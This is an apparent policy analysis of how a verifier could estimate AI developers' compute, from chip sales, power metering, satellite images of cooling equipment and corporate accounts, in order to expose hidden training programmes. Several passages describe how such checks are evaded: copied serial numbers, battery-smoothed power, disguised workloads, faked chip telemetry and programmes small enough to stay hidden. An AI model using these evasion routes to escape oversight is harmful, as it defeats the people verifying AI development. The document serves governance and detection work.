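By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these chips were running. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were in use, which is the number sold by the end of September. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were in use.

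The lag therefore leaves 4 to 8 million H100e that may have been running or may have been in crates. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Fleet (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
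| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ambiguity is two to five times as large as OpenAI's fleet. At its upper end, it is at least as large as all five fleets combined, about 6.1 million. These estimates use disclosed power capacity where available, which largely avoids the installation lag but has its own errors.

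A few months matter this much because the stock is growing so fast. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so a fifth of all the AI compute ever sold had shipped in the final quarter. At that rate the stock grows by almost 10% a month. A verifier who misdates a fleet by one month could make an error larger than the entire hidden programme.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". These figures leave out any time between Nvidia booking its revenue and the hardware being delivered. For example, Nvidia may book revenue when it sells chips to a server builder, which then has to assemble, test and ship the machine. The full lag may therefore be longer than the one quarter that Epoch AI assumes in its reference case.

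Financial calendars add a smaller error. Nvidia's financial year ends in January and Broadcom's ends around the start of November, so Epoch AI has to interpolate their sales by calendar quarter.

Chips can also sit unused for reasons unrelated to engineering. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, so this is around 600,000 H100e. A count based on sales would include them in supply, although nobody could train anything on them until they were moved or installed in Hong Kong.

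The problem has grown since 2025. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, equal to 2 million H100e. A one-quarter lag on Google's chips alone now leaves more computing capacity uncertain than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025.

A verifier who can compel records could work out the lag from delivery notes and the dates on which the owner accepted each group of servers, which would show when the chip-hours began. Time that chips spend spare or idle after that date should be counted separately from the lag, since the owner could have used them.

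### Owners and users

A verifier wants to know who used the chips, but sales records lead only to the buyer, and the first difficulty is identifying that buyer. Nvidia has repeatedly said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, without giving each one's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners combines this with analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. It attributes 21% of Nvidia's 2025 sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google and, with more uncertainty, 7–8% to Oracle. The remaining 40% or so went to xAI, Chinese customers and a large group of other buyers for which there is no comprehensive breakdown.

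OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, so counting chips by owner would attribute almost none to them. For Google DeepMind, the same method would give too high a number. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other parts of the company. This is why the estimate for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million H100e, while the range for SpaceXAI, which mostly uses two well-studied data centres, is much narrower.

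Those two data centres also show how quickly the user can change. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its competitor Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre of about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year. None of the chips moved, so shipping records, satellite pictures and xAI's list of assets would look the same before and after the deal.

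If both companies include Colossus 1 in their declarations, the verifier counts 300,000 H100e twice. If neither does, an amount several times larger than the hidden programme is missing from both balances. Even an honest one-month disagreement about the handover date would put 216 million chip-hours in dispute, about three times what a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs at 40% utilisation.

The price is also not enough to determine how much compute was provided. At $2 per H100-hour, $15 billion would pay for about 860,000 H100s for a year, nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 1. The share of Colossus 2 accounts for part of the difference, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may also be paying a large premium.

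Some compute is hard to assign. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, and the chips that serve those customers are probably missing from the figures OpenAI publishes. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, with 50% as an upper limit. OpenAI receives some of the revenue but doesn't control the machines, so it would make more sense for Microsoft to declare them. The simplest general rule would be to make one named company responsible for each chip in each hour, and to have every lease and sublease record when that responsibility passes to another company.

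### Smuggled chips

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This fits the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which is 466,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Many were Blackwells, so the estimate in computing power is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) (290,000 to 1.6 million), or about 3% of the world's stock. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar figure of 452,000, but that is in H100e and corresponds to 378,000 chips.

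Epoch AI made the estimate by combining two methods. The first starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 157,000 in total, or 282,000 H100e. The researchers reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. They then scaled it up, assuming that the known cases are about a quarter of the total, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The result was about 530,000 H100e.

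The one-quarter figure is the weakest part of the estimate. It is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate. Two of the listed cases also account for nearly 90% of the list's computing power.

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave an estimate of about 700,000 H100e over the two years.

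The two results are close, but each has an uncertainty range of roughly tenfold, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's agreement with that estimate is not fully independent, because its second method borrowed parts of the CNAS model. CNAS described its data on how many chips online sellers had in stock as patchy and likely unreliable.

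One of the two large cases involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Press reports said that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, and that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a difference of about 50,000. Epoch AI treats this difference as uncertain evidence, and its model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

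C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, has traced other routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Most of this evidence comes from investigations after the fact. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the US Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The agency does use licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and checks on foreign buyers. Feldgoise said these methods detect smuggling, but that preventing all of it would be impossible.

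### Checking where the chips are

The main proposal for closing this gap is location verification, which would let a regulator check where a chip is after its sale. The leading method measures how long a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 1,500 km in five milliseconds, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. A late reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a slow network could also have caused the delay.

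CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is a careful and fairly lukewarm assessment. It judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only this timing method and physical inspections passed. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. It recommends timing checks for the whole stock of chips and inspections to follow up suspicious results.

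Copied serial numbers can mislead an inspector. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress quotes a 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines before an inspection. An auditor who only reads labels could therefore count a server that isn't there. It is much safer to check an electronic proof of identity from the chip itself.

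IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The two may disagree partly because CSET also wants inspections and an independent operator for the servers. CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks its significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

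A chip's location also doesn't show how the chip is used, which makes location checks less useful for a compute balance. A chip could pass a location check in an approved building in Malaysia while a company in another country rents it to train an agent. Current US export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips this way, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these rentals.

### Why one developer's balance isn't enough

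If a developer uses a chip that was never counted in its supply, the chip leaves no residual in the developer's accounts, because its hours are absent from both sides of the subtraction.

In an invented example, chip makers have sold 1,000,000 H100e in a world with three developers. The developers declare fleets of 400,000, 350,000 and 200,000, and each shows honest records of what every declared chip did. All three balances close with a residual of zero. The other 50,000 H100e went to a trading company that secretly runs them for the first developer. That developer's invoices wouldn't list these chips, because it never bought them. The verifier can find them only by adding up what all owners declare and comparing the total with what the makers sold.

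Similarly, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an early nuclear inspection system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons during inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system considerably.

A count across all owners would have to add up the chips held by every cloud company, reseller and government, including Chinese-made chips where the rule covers them. It would then have to subtract chips that have worn out or are still in transit. Such a count can't find a programme of 35,000–87,000 H100e using public data, because the installation lag alone is at least 45 times larger, and the estimates of Nvidia's sales and Amazon's chips have each been wrong by more than 700,000. Public data might reveal a diversion as large as a major developer's fleet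 if it were concentrated in one country.

Finding something smaller would require a register that tracks individual chips, as Cullen proposed in 2022. CSET similarly recommends, for export controls, that one body should know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. The verifier would no longer have to estimate prices or lags, because the register would also list chips sitting in warehouses. If a chip went missing, an investigator could start from its serial number and last known owner.

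The register would be weakest on chips sold before it opened, because the verifier would have to rely on their owners to enter them. If the computing power sold each year keeps growing 2.5-fold annually, as Epoch AI finds it has since 2024, then two years after the register opened these older chips would make up only about a sixth of all the compute ever sold. Nvidia's chips probably last three to six years, so most of the older ones would have stopped working a few years after that.

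## Checking the chip count against electricity use

Electricity records give a verifier a second estimate of a developer's chip count. This estimate mostly avoids the delay between buying and installing chips, because only installed chips draw power. The records also cover chips the developer never bought in its own name, such as smuggled ones, if those chips run behind a meter the verifier can read.

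A hidden programme of 35,000–87,000 H100e would draw roughly 38–95 MW for its computing equipment alone, at the average efficiency of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. That is the power used by 30,000 to 75,000 American homes, but at a large data centre it could fall within the ordinary error of a power-based estimate.

### From facility power to chips

The electricity entering a data centre also runs cooling, lighting and power conversion equipment. What remains for servers, networking and storage is the *IT power*, and the ratio of facility power to IT power is the *power usage effectiveness* (PUE). The method that Epoch AI uses for individual data centres, rearranged to start from the meter, is:

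number of chips = facility power ÷ (PUE × IT overhead × server power per chip)

Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the processors, memory and other parts in its server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

An H100 has a rated power of 700 W. Adding its share of the server's power brings this to 1,275 W, and adding IT overhead brings it to about 1,450 W. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for most other operators, so a facility needs between 1.7 and 2 kW per H100. A 100 MW facility could run about 57,000 H100s at the lower PUE and 49,000 at the higher one.

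Those are peak values, for hot days when the cooling works hardest. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09. A verifier who has a year's energy bill needs the average, because using 1.2 for a site that averages 1.09 would understate the energy reaching the computers by about 9%.

Getting the chip mix wrong can cause a larger error. Epoch AI estimates that each Blackwell chip in a GB200 server needs 2,090 W of IT power but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so one H100e takes about 830 W instead of 1,450 W. Other makers' chips complicate the conversion further. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had to guess how much of that power went to Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowered the estimated fleet from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. That difference is more than twice the size of the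 largest hidden programme.

The figures also go out of date with each chip generation. A rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin system uses 190 to 230 kW, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). A GB200 rack with the same number of chips uses about 132 kW, based on Epoch AI's server figures.

### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its power capacity over several years. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave the figures while arguing that the company's revenue follows its compute. Epoch AI treats them as year-end values and has converted them into chips:

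| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated fleet (H100e) | Power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kW |

Estimated computing power grew faster than electrical power over the two years, about 17-fold compared with 9.5-fold, because OpenAI added newer chips. A verifier who multiplied the 2025 electrical power figure by the 2024 ratio of computing power to electrical power would get about 1.22 million H100e, which is 30% too low. The missing 520,000 H100e would be enough to run six programmes the size of the largest hidden one.

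But Epoch AI calculated the fleets from the power figures, so the falling ratio isn't independent evidence about OpenAI's chips. It assumed that each year's new capacity had the same mix of Nvidia models as Nvidia's overall sales, after a delay for installation. If OpenAI got Blackwells earlier than the average customer, its fleet was larger than the estimate. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending was within 6% of Epoch AI's for 2025 but almost a third higher for 2024.

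Friar also didn't say whether the gigawatts meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI thinks IT power is about 90% likely, partly because the fleet would otherwise be surprisingly small, at just over 1 million H100e. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW can also put the figure off by up to 50 MW. At the 2025 ratio, that is about 46,000 H100e, as large as a hidden programme in the 2–5% range. A verifier with the power to compel records could settle both points by asking for the definition and the unrounded number.

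### Capacity, draw and energy

People use "capacity" for several quantities that an auditor has to keep apart:

| Quantity | Meaning | Where a verifier finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted capacity | The most power the site may take from the grid | Grid connection agreement |
| Installed capacity | The power the equipment would use at its full rating | Equipment lists; indirectly, generator permits and images of cooling units |
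| Peak draw | The highest power the site actually used | Detailed meter data; some utility bills |
| Energy billed | Total use over the billing period | Utility bill |

A grid agreement is the weakest evidence of how many chips exist, because a company may reserve power long before it has equipment to use it. The think tank interface notes that contracted grid capacity is often underused and that clusters shared by several clients typically run at 30–40% utilisation.

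Estimates based on peak power draw err in the opposite direction and undercount the chips. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of H100 servers ten times a second and used the results to simulate a year at two data centres (*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*). At a 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning, power peaked at about 7.3 MW, even with every server busy. At a 1 MW inference site, the peak was 0.8 MW. A verifier who took the training site's peak for its installed capacity would miss more than a quarter of the servers.

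### Estimating power from outside

A verifier without the operator's records can estimate a data centre's IT power from its cooling equipment, since almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI identifies the cooling units in satellite images, estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, and calculates IT power from the total. At a Google building in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 MW of cooling for seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

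Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated an implausible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious external cooling, yet can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

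Combining sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Repeated satellite pictures show when the builders finish a roof or install cooling, and thermal images from drones help show when a site starts running.

A verifier first has to find the site. Epoch AI's database covers roughly 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI warns that the database may be missing many data centres below 100 MW. A building for the hidden programme could be below 100 MW even with cooling included, unless the programme was near the top of its range.

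Some sites generate their own electricity *behind the meter* (it never passes through the utility's meter), so a large data centre can have a small utility bill. In the United States, gas turbines and diesel backup generators need air-quality permits, which often list their number and capacity. These permits show how much the equipment could supply, but working out how much it ran takes fuel purchase records or readings from the generators' own meters.

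Backup generators are also an unreliable guide to a site's size. Operators often buy enough to cover peak demand, but sometimes they buy far fewer, especially at the largest AI sites. Adding grid, turbine and backup capacity together could count the same load two or three times, because one source may be there to replace another. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and compare the metered power with the site's cooling, electrical equipment and heat.

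### How many busy chips a bill allows

An energy bill is more useful than a capacity figure for a compute balance because it covers a period, as chip-hours do. The conversion must allow for idle servers, which also use electricity:

busy share = (average power − power if all idle) ÷ (power if all busy − power if all idle)

The simulated training site has 2,840 servers with four H100s each, which would use 1.2 MW if all were idle and about 7.1 MW if all were busy. When they were busy 60% of the time, the site averaged 4.74 MW, or about 3,400 MWh in a 30-day month, excluding cooling. Given the correct idle and busy power, the formula gives 60%. But a verifier who assumed that busy servers drew their full rated power, 10 MW in total, would get 40% and miss a third of the busy hours.

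To avoid missing hidden work, the verifier should therefore assume the lowest plausible power for a busy chip, which gives the largest number of busy chips consistent with the electricity bill. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements of about 300 W for an H100 handling one request at a time and 600 W for one handling 128, so the same energy could supply twice as many lightly loaded chips as heavily loaded ones.

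Idle power varies too. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W per idle H100, and *The Model Parking Tax* (Vadari, 2026) found that keeping a chip ready to serve a model adds 26–67 W. The extra power didn't depend on how much of the chip's memory the model filled, and changing one driver setting removed nearly all of it. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 idle H100s, that setting could account for up to 6.7 MW, enough to run almost 10,000 H100s at their rated power. An auditor should measure idle power on the developer's own machines before subtracting it.

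An electricity bill is an even poorer guide to how much computation the busy chips did. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, an inference server's power levelled off at fewer than 100 requests per second, while its token output kept growing at much higher request rates. Baker and colleagues explain why power and computation can diverge. Chips also use energy to move data to and from memory, and lose some as leakage. Raising the clock speed increases power faster than it increases the number of operations, and cooling limits how fast a chip can run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Training programs may also repeat calculations to save memory, which uses electricity but doesn't add to the operations the model itself requires.

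Baker and colleagues still think a verifier could estimate operations from power with small errors if the workload is known. If it is unknown, the verifier might get only a set of possible estimates, such as one for training and another for serving customers. The developer would then have to produce the results of one of those workloads. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a conservative upper limit on the hidden computation that a power record allows, without identifying the type of work. That suits a residual, which is also an amount, but a limit on total computation can't show whether an agent was being trained.

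### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use too similar an amount of power on average to tell them apart. A busy server in the simulated training site averaged about 2.5 kW, and one running inference at a high request rate used about 2.8 kW. The timing differs more. Demand at Vercellino and colleagues' inference site followed user activity, rising after 9 in the morning and falling after 10 at night. But their training site also had a daily pattern, because researchers submitted more jobs during the day, and both patterns faded at high utilisation. Steady power use overnight is therefore only a reason to investigate further.

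More frequent power measurements can reveal AI training. In conventional large-scale training, all the chips calculate together and then exchange results, a cycle that takes about a second and makes the whole site's power rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a method that follows this cycle even as its speed drifts. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. In small-scale tests, the only effective disguise they found roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed for training.

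The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so ordinary billing data are useless here. Batteries could erase the signal by smoothing the load, and operators have a legitimate reason to do this because it protects the grid. Other equipment with a similar power cycle can cause false alarms.

A more serious limitation is that a small hidden programme could go unnoticed. In the simulations, the main training run used 90% of the power going to AI work. Even when the site was meant to be compliant, the background included four smaller runs that together used 5%. A programme using 2–5% of a fleet would resemble that background if the developer spread it evenly, but it could stand out if it filled one building.

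Sensors on individual chips avoid this dilution. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Training stood out mainly because of the short, quiet phase in which the chip updates the model. Three of the four methods they tried for disguising the workload failed at least 99% of the time. The fourth was harder to detect until they added a rule aimed at the update phase.

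Every training recording in that study contained at least one complete update. Agent training consists mostly of rollouts, so a five-second recording could easily fall between updates. Updates might still be visible over hours of recording, but these studies didn't test that. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying chip activity from power alone will be hard when the operator is a determined state, and easier if the verifier gets temporary access to the code. Kimpson's monitor also requires access to the operator's chips to record the declared work.

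### Shared sites and finer meters

Many data centres serve several companies, and a single meter for the whole site can't show how much electricity each one uses. Epoch AI often doesn't know who uses a site, or how much of it, because cloud companies keep these arrangements secret. The verifier would need a meter for each customer's section as well as the rental records.

Metering closer to the chip also removes other equipment from the calculation. In Epoch AI's conversion, an H100 accounts for only 34–40% of the power at the facility meter. If the verifier misjudges the power used by everything else by 10%, the error equals 15–19% of the chip's own power. With a meter on the server, the same mistake produces an error of about 8% of the chip's power, and a sensor on the chip eliminates this error.

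According to Baker and colleagues, measuring power use in more detail takes more equipment. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, and meters on the power distribution units can cover individual servers, with sealed enclosures and cameras to reveal tampering. Measuring each chip precisely may require a redesigned server and thousands of extra devices.

Nvidia chips already report their own power. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine built-in readings, including power, temperature and clock speed, taken once a second with no measurable slowdown. However, software under the operator's control collects these readings, and Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could invent them or replay old ones. Even genuine power readings can be off by about 5%, according to Nvidia documentation that Vercellino and colleagues cite. Random errors would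 mostly cancel out across a large fleet, but a bias shared by every chip would remain, and a 5% bias would be as large as the biggest programme in the 2–5% range.

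## Estimating compute from capital spending, depreciation and leases

A company that owns its chips has to account for them to its investors. A verifier can therefore use its financial statements to make another estimate of supply, alongside those based on chip sales and electricity. Outside auditors check the annual figures, and inventing them is illegal. However, accountants record what things cost, and the published figures rarely separate accelerators from other equipment.

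The method suits Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company), but it is of little use for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips.

### What the accounts contain

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is spending on things a company will use for years, such as buildings and servers. The company spreads the cost over the asset's *useful life* instead of counting it all as an expense at purchase, and the part it charges each year is *depreciation*. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses. If the company assumes eight years instead, the annual charge halves and profits rise, "though nothing real has changed". The cost not yet charged is the chip's *book value*.

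Several items in the accounts lead to a number of chips, some more directly than others:

| Item | What it records | Route to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Spending on long-lived assets during the period | Take the share spent on servers and divide by the cost per H100e |
| Property and equipment by class | Original cost of the land, buildings, servers and so on that the company still owns | Divide the cost of the servers by the average price in the years the company bought them |
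| Construction in progress | Assets the company has paid for but not yet put to use | Subtract any servers in this category to get the chips in service |
| Depreciation | The part of the cost charged this year | Multiply the yearly charge on servers by their useful life to recover the cost, then divide by price |
| Finance leases | Long leases that accountants treat much like purchases | Count leased servers as if bought; leased buildings contain no chips of their own |
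| Operating leases | Other leases, which stay out of capex | Divide the rent on any equipment by the rental price of a chip |
| Purchase commitments | Contracts for future deliveries | At best, an upper limit on chips still to come |

### From dollars to chips

Capital expenditure is the most direct route, because companies report it every quarter:

chips bought (H100e) = capital expenditure × share spent on servers ÷ cost per H100e

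A hypothetical company spends $10 billion, 55–75% of it on servers. At $15,000–25,000 per H100e, this buys between 220,000 and 500,000 H100e.

Disclosures from 2026 can replace the invented server share. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet as saying that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its capex that quarter on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs (general-purpose processors), according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026).

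The price is harder to update. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were priced at $33,000–42,000 around the start of 2025, or $13,000–17,000 per H100e. One breakdown of H100 prices adds 38% for the rest of the server, which would raise the cost to $18,000–23,000 per H100e. But Epoch AI also notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that trend held, the cost would have fallen to roughly $12,000–15,000 by the third quarter of 2026.

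With a server share of 65–75%, $10 billion buys 280,000–420,000 H100e at the older price and 430,000–625,000 at the newer one. The ranges don't overlap, so using a price less than two years old could cause a larger error than all the other uncertainties in the calculation. The true cost may lie between the two prices, because memory has become much more expensive. The combined range is 280,000–625,000, proportionally about as wide as the invented range.

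Three-quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion for the quarter is about $34 billion, or 1.5–2.8 million H100e. The gap between the low and high estimates is about 15 times the largest hidden programme in the 2–5% range. Both estimates may also be too high, because Microsoft (2026) said in its July earnings call that customers were building on both AI and non-AI infrastructure, so some of the money went on ordinary servers. If a third of the $34 billion went on those servers, the estimate falls to 1.0–1.9 million H100e.

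The server share also has to be up to date. Microsoft spent nearly $35 billion in the same quarter of 2025, roughly half of it on short-lived assets, according to CIO Dive. Its total spending therefore grew by about 30% over the year, while its spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled. Amazon's total needs another adjustment first, because it includes spending on warehouses. Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65%, of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026.

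Google's spending should be converted to compute at a different price because Google designs many of its own chips. At the Nvidia prices above, 65% of Alphabet's $51.4 billion, or about $33 billion, would buy 1.5–2.8 million H100e. This is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e that quarter, but the agreement is partly luck. At Epoch AI's estimate of $12,000 for a recent TPU, those chips would have cost less than $10 billion, or under $5,000 per H100e. The rest of the $33 billion went to the servers around them, networking, Nvidia chips and ordinary computing, but Alphabet doesn't publish the split. Some of the TPUs may not be in capex, because Google also sells TPU systems, and companies record goods for sale as *inventory*.

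### When the books move and the chips don't

Suppose a company has $10 billion of two-year-old servers with a four-year life. It charges $2.5 billion a year in depreciation, and a verifier who multiplies this by four gets the correct $10 billion. The company then decides the servers will last five years. It has $5 billion left to charge over three more years, so the yearly charge drops to $1.67 billion. Multiplying by the old life now gives $6.7 billion of servers, and multiplying by the new one gives $8.3 billion. At $20,000 per H100e, a fleet of 500,000 H100e appears to have shrunk to 333,000 or 417,000.

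Meta made a change of this kind in 2025, which reduced its depreciation over nine months by $2.3 billion, to almost $13 billion, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). The charge was about 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, with the same machines running.

An *impairment* is a sudden write-down. Under US rules, as Rajgopal explains, a company has to write equipment down to its market value if the cash it expects from using and eventually disposing of the equipment falls below book value. The test usually covers a group of assets rather than single chips. If a company writes $6 billion of servers down to $3 billion, its later depreciation halves, and a verifier working from depreciation would estimate half as many chips even though all of them can still compute. Conversely, a company that scraps fully depreciated servers loses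 chips while its total book value stays the same.

A change in how a company accounts for its buildings can distort an estimate of its chip purchases. From July 2026, Microsoft assumes that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15. US accountants usually treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year building but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which don't count as capex. BTW Media reports that the company's expected capex for 2026 fell from roughly $190 billion to $175 billion, while its investment plans stayed the same. A verifier who converted this $15 billion drop into chips in the usual way would underestimate Microsoft's planned purchases by 420,000–940,000 H100e.

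In October, Microsoft lowered the figure again, to $170 billion, this time because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The second cut reflects a real delay, but a verifier couldn't tell it apart from the first without reading the explanations.

The lease change probably also affected the share of Microsoft's capex spent on short-lived assets such as servers, which rose from about 66% to 75% in one quarter. The earlier quarter's capex included $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data centre sites, and without them the share would already have been about 77%. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) interprets the rise as a sign that Microsoft was giving priority to equipment that earns money quickly. There is some truth in this, since spending on short-lived assets rose from about $27 billion to $34 billion.

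The accounts also include very large sums for leases that have not started and for future purchases. These sums add no chip-hours to the present period, and the chips they concern may not exist yet. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not started, mostly for data centres. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) cites Alphabet's quarterly report, which lists $130.5 billion of such leases for data centres and energy, along with $924.4 billion of purchase commitments. The purchase commitments equal more than four years of Alphabet's capex at its current rate, but they cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers.

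Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion in guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment. It may have to pay if a tenant defaults, but it does not own the chips in these data centres. A verifier could use a list of the sites to look for compute that Google might be able to use without owning.

Ownership through a separate company causes a similar problem. Meta owns 20% of data centre projects in Texas and Louisiana that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will begin leasing the sites in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald couldn't tell whether Meta's 20% would appear in its capex or elsewhere on its balance sheet.

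### The dispute over how long chips last

Useful lives have become controversial because small changes to them can change profit by billions of dollars. Alphabet and Microsoft assumed three years for servers in 2020 and now assume six. In 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, as Slashdot reported, while Meta extended its estimate. The investor Michael Burry thinks these lives are much too long and estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years based on how long they have used them, according to the National Law Review.

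Burry and other critics argue from economics. Fortune (2026) describes an article in which one of them, Brightman, considers a chip's useful life over once its revenue no longer covers the costs of buying, running and financing it. Brightman thinks this takes about three years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says the company's chips and servers have a useful life of five to six years. Satya Nadella of Microsoft argues that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

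A verifier, however, needs to know how long the chips can keep computing. Darden's *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a business-school teaching case, has students consider a chip that could work for a decade but be economically obsolete in two years. Such a chip would be a bad investment but could still train an agent. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* calculates that Microsoft's cloud kept several older Nvidia models in service for seven to nine years after launch. Even if Burry is right about profits, that would not be a reason for a verifier to remove any chip from the estimated supply.

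How long chips physically last matters less than the size of the dispute suggests, because old chips make up a small part of a growing fleet. If a company's purchases grow 2.5-fold a year in H100e, as worldwide sales have, chips more than three years old account for only about 6% of its total purchases. Retiring every chip at three years instead of six would therefore change the estimated supply by about 6%, which is still slightly more than the largest hidden programme as a share of its fleet. If purchases only doubled each year, the difference would be almost 11%.

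A company may also sell its old chips. They then leave its books but still run in the buyer's hands, so the verifier should transfer them to the buyer's supply rather than assume they have worn out.

### Parent companies and their AI laboratories

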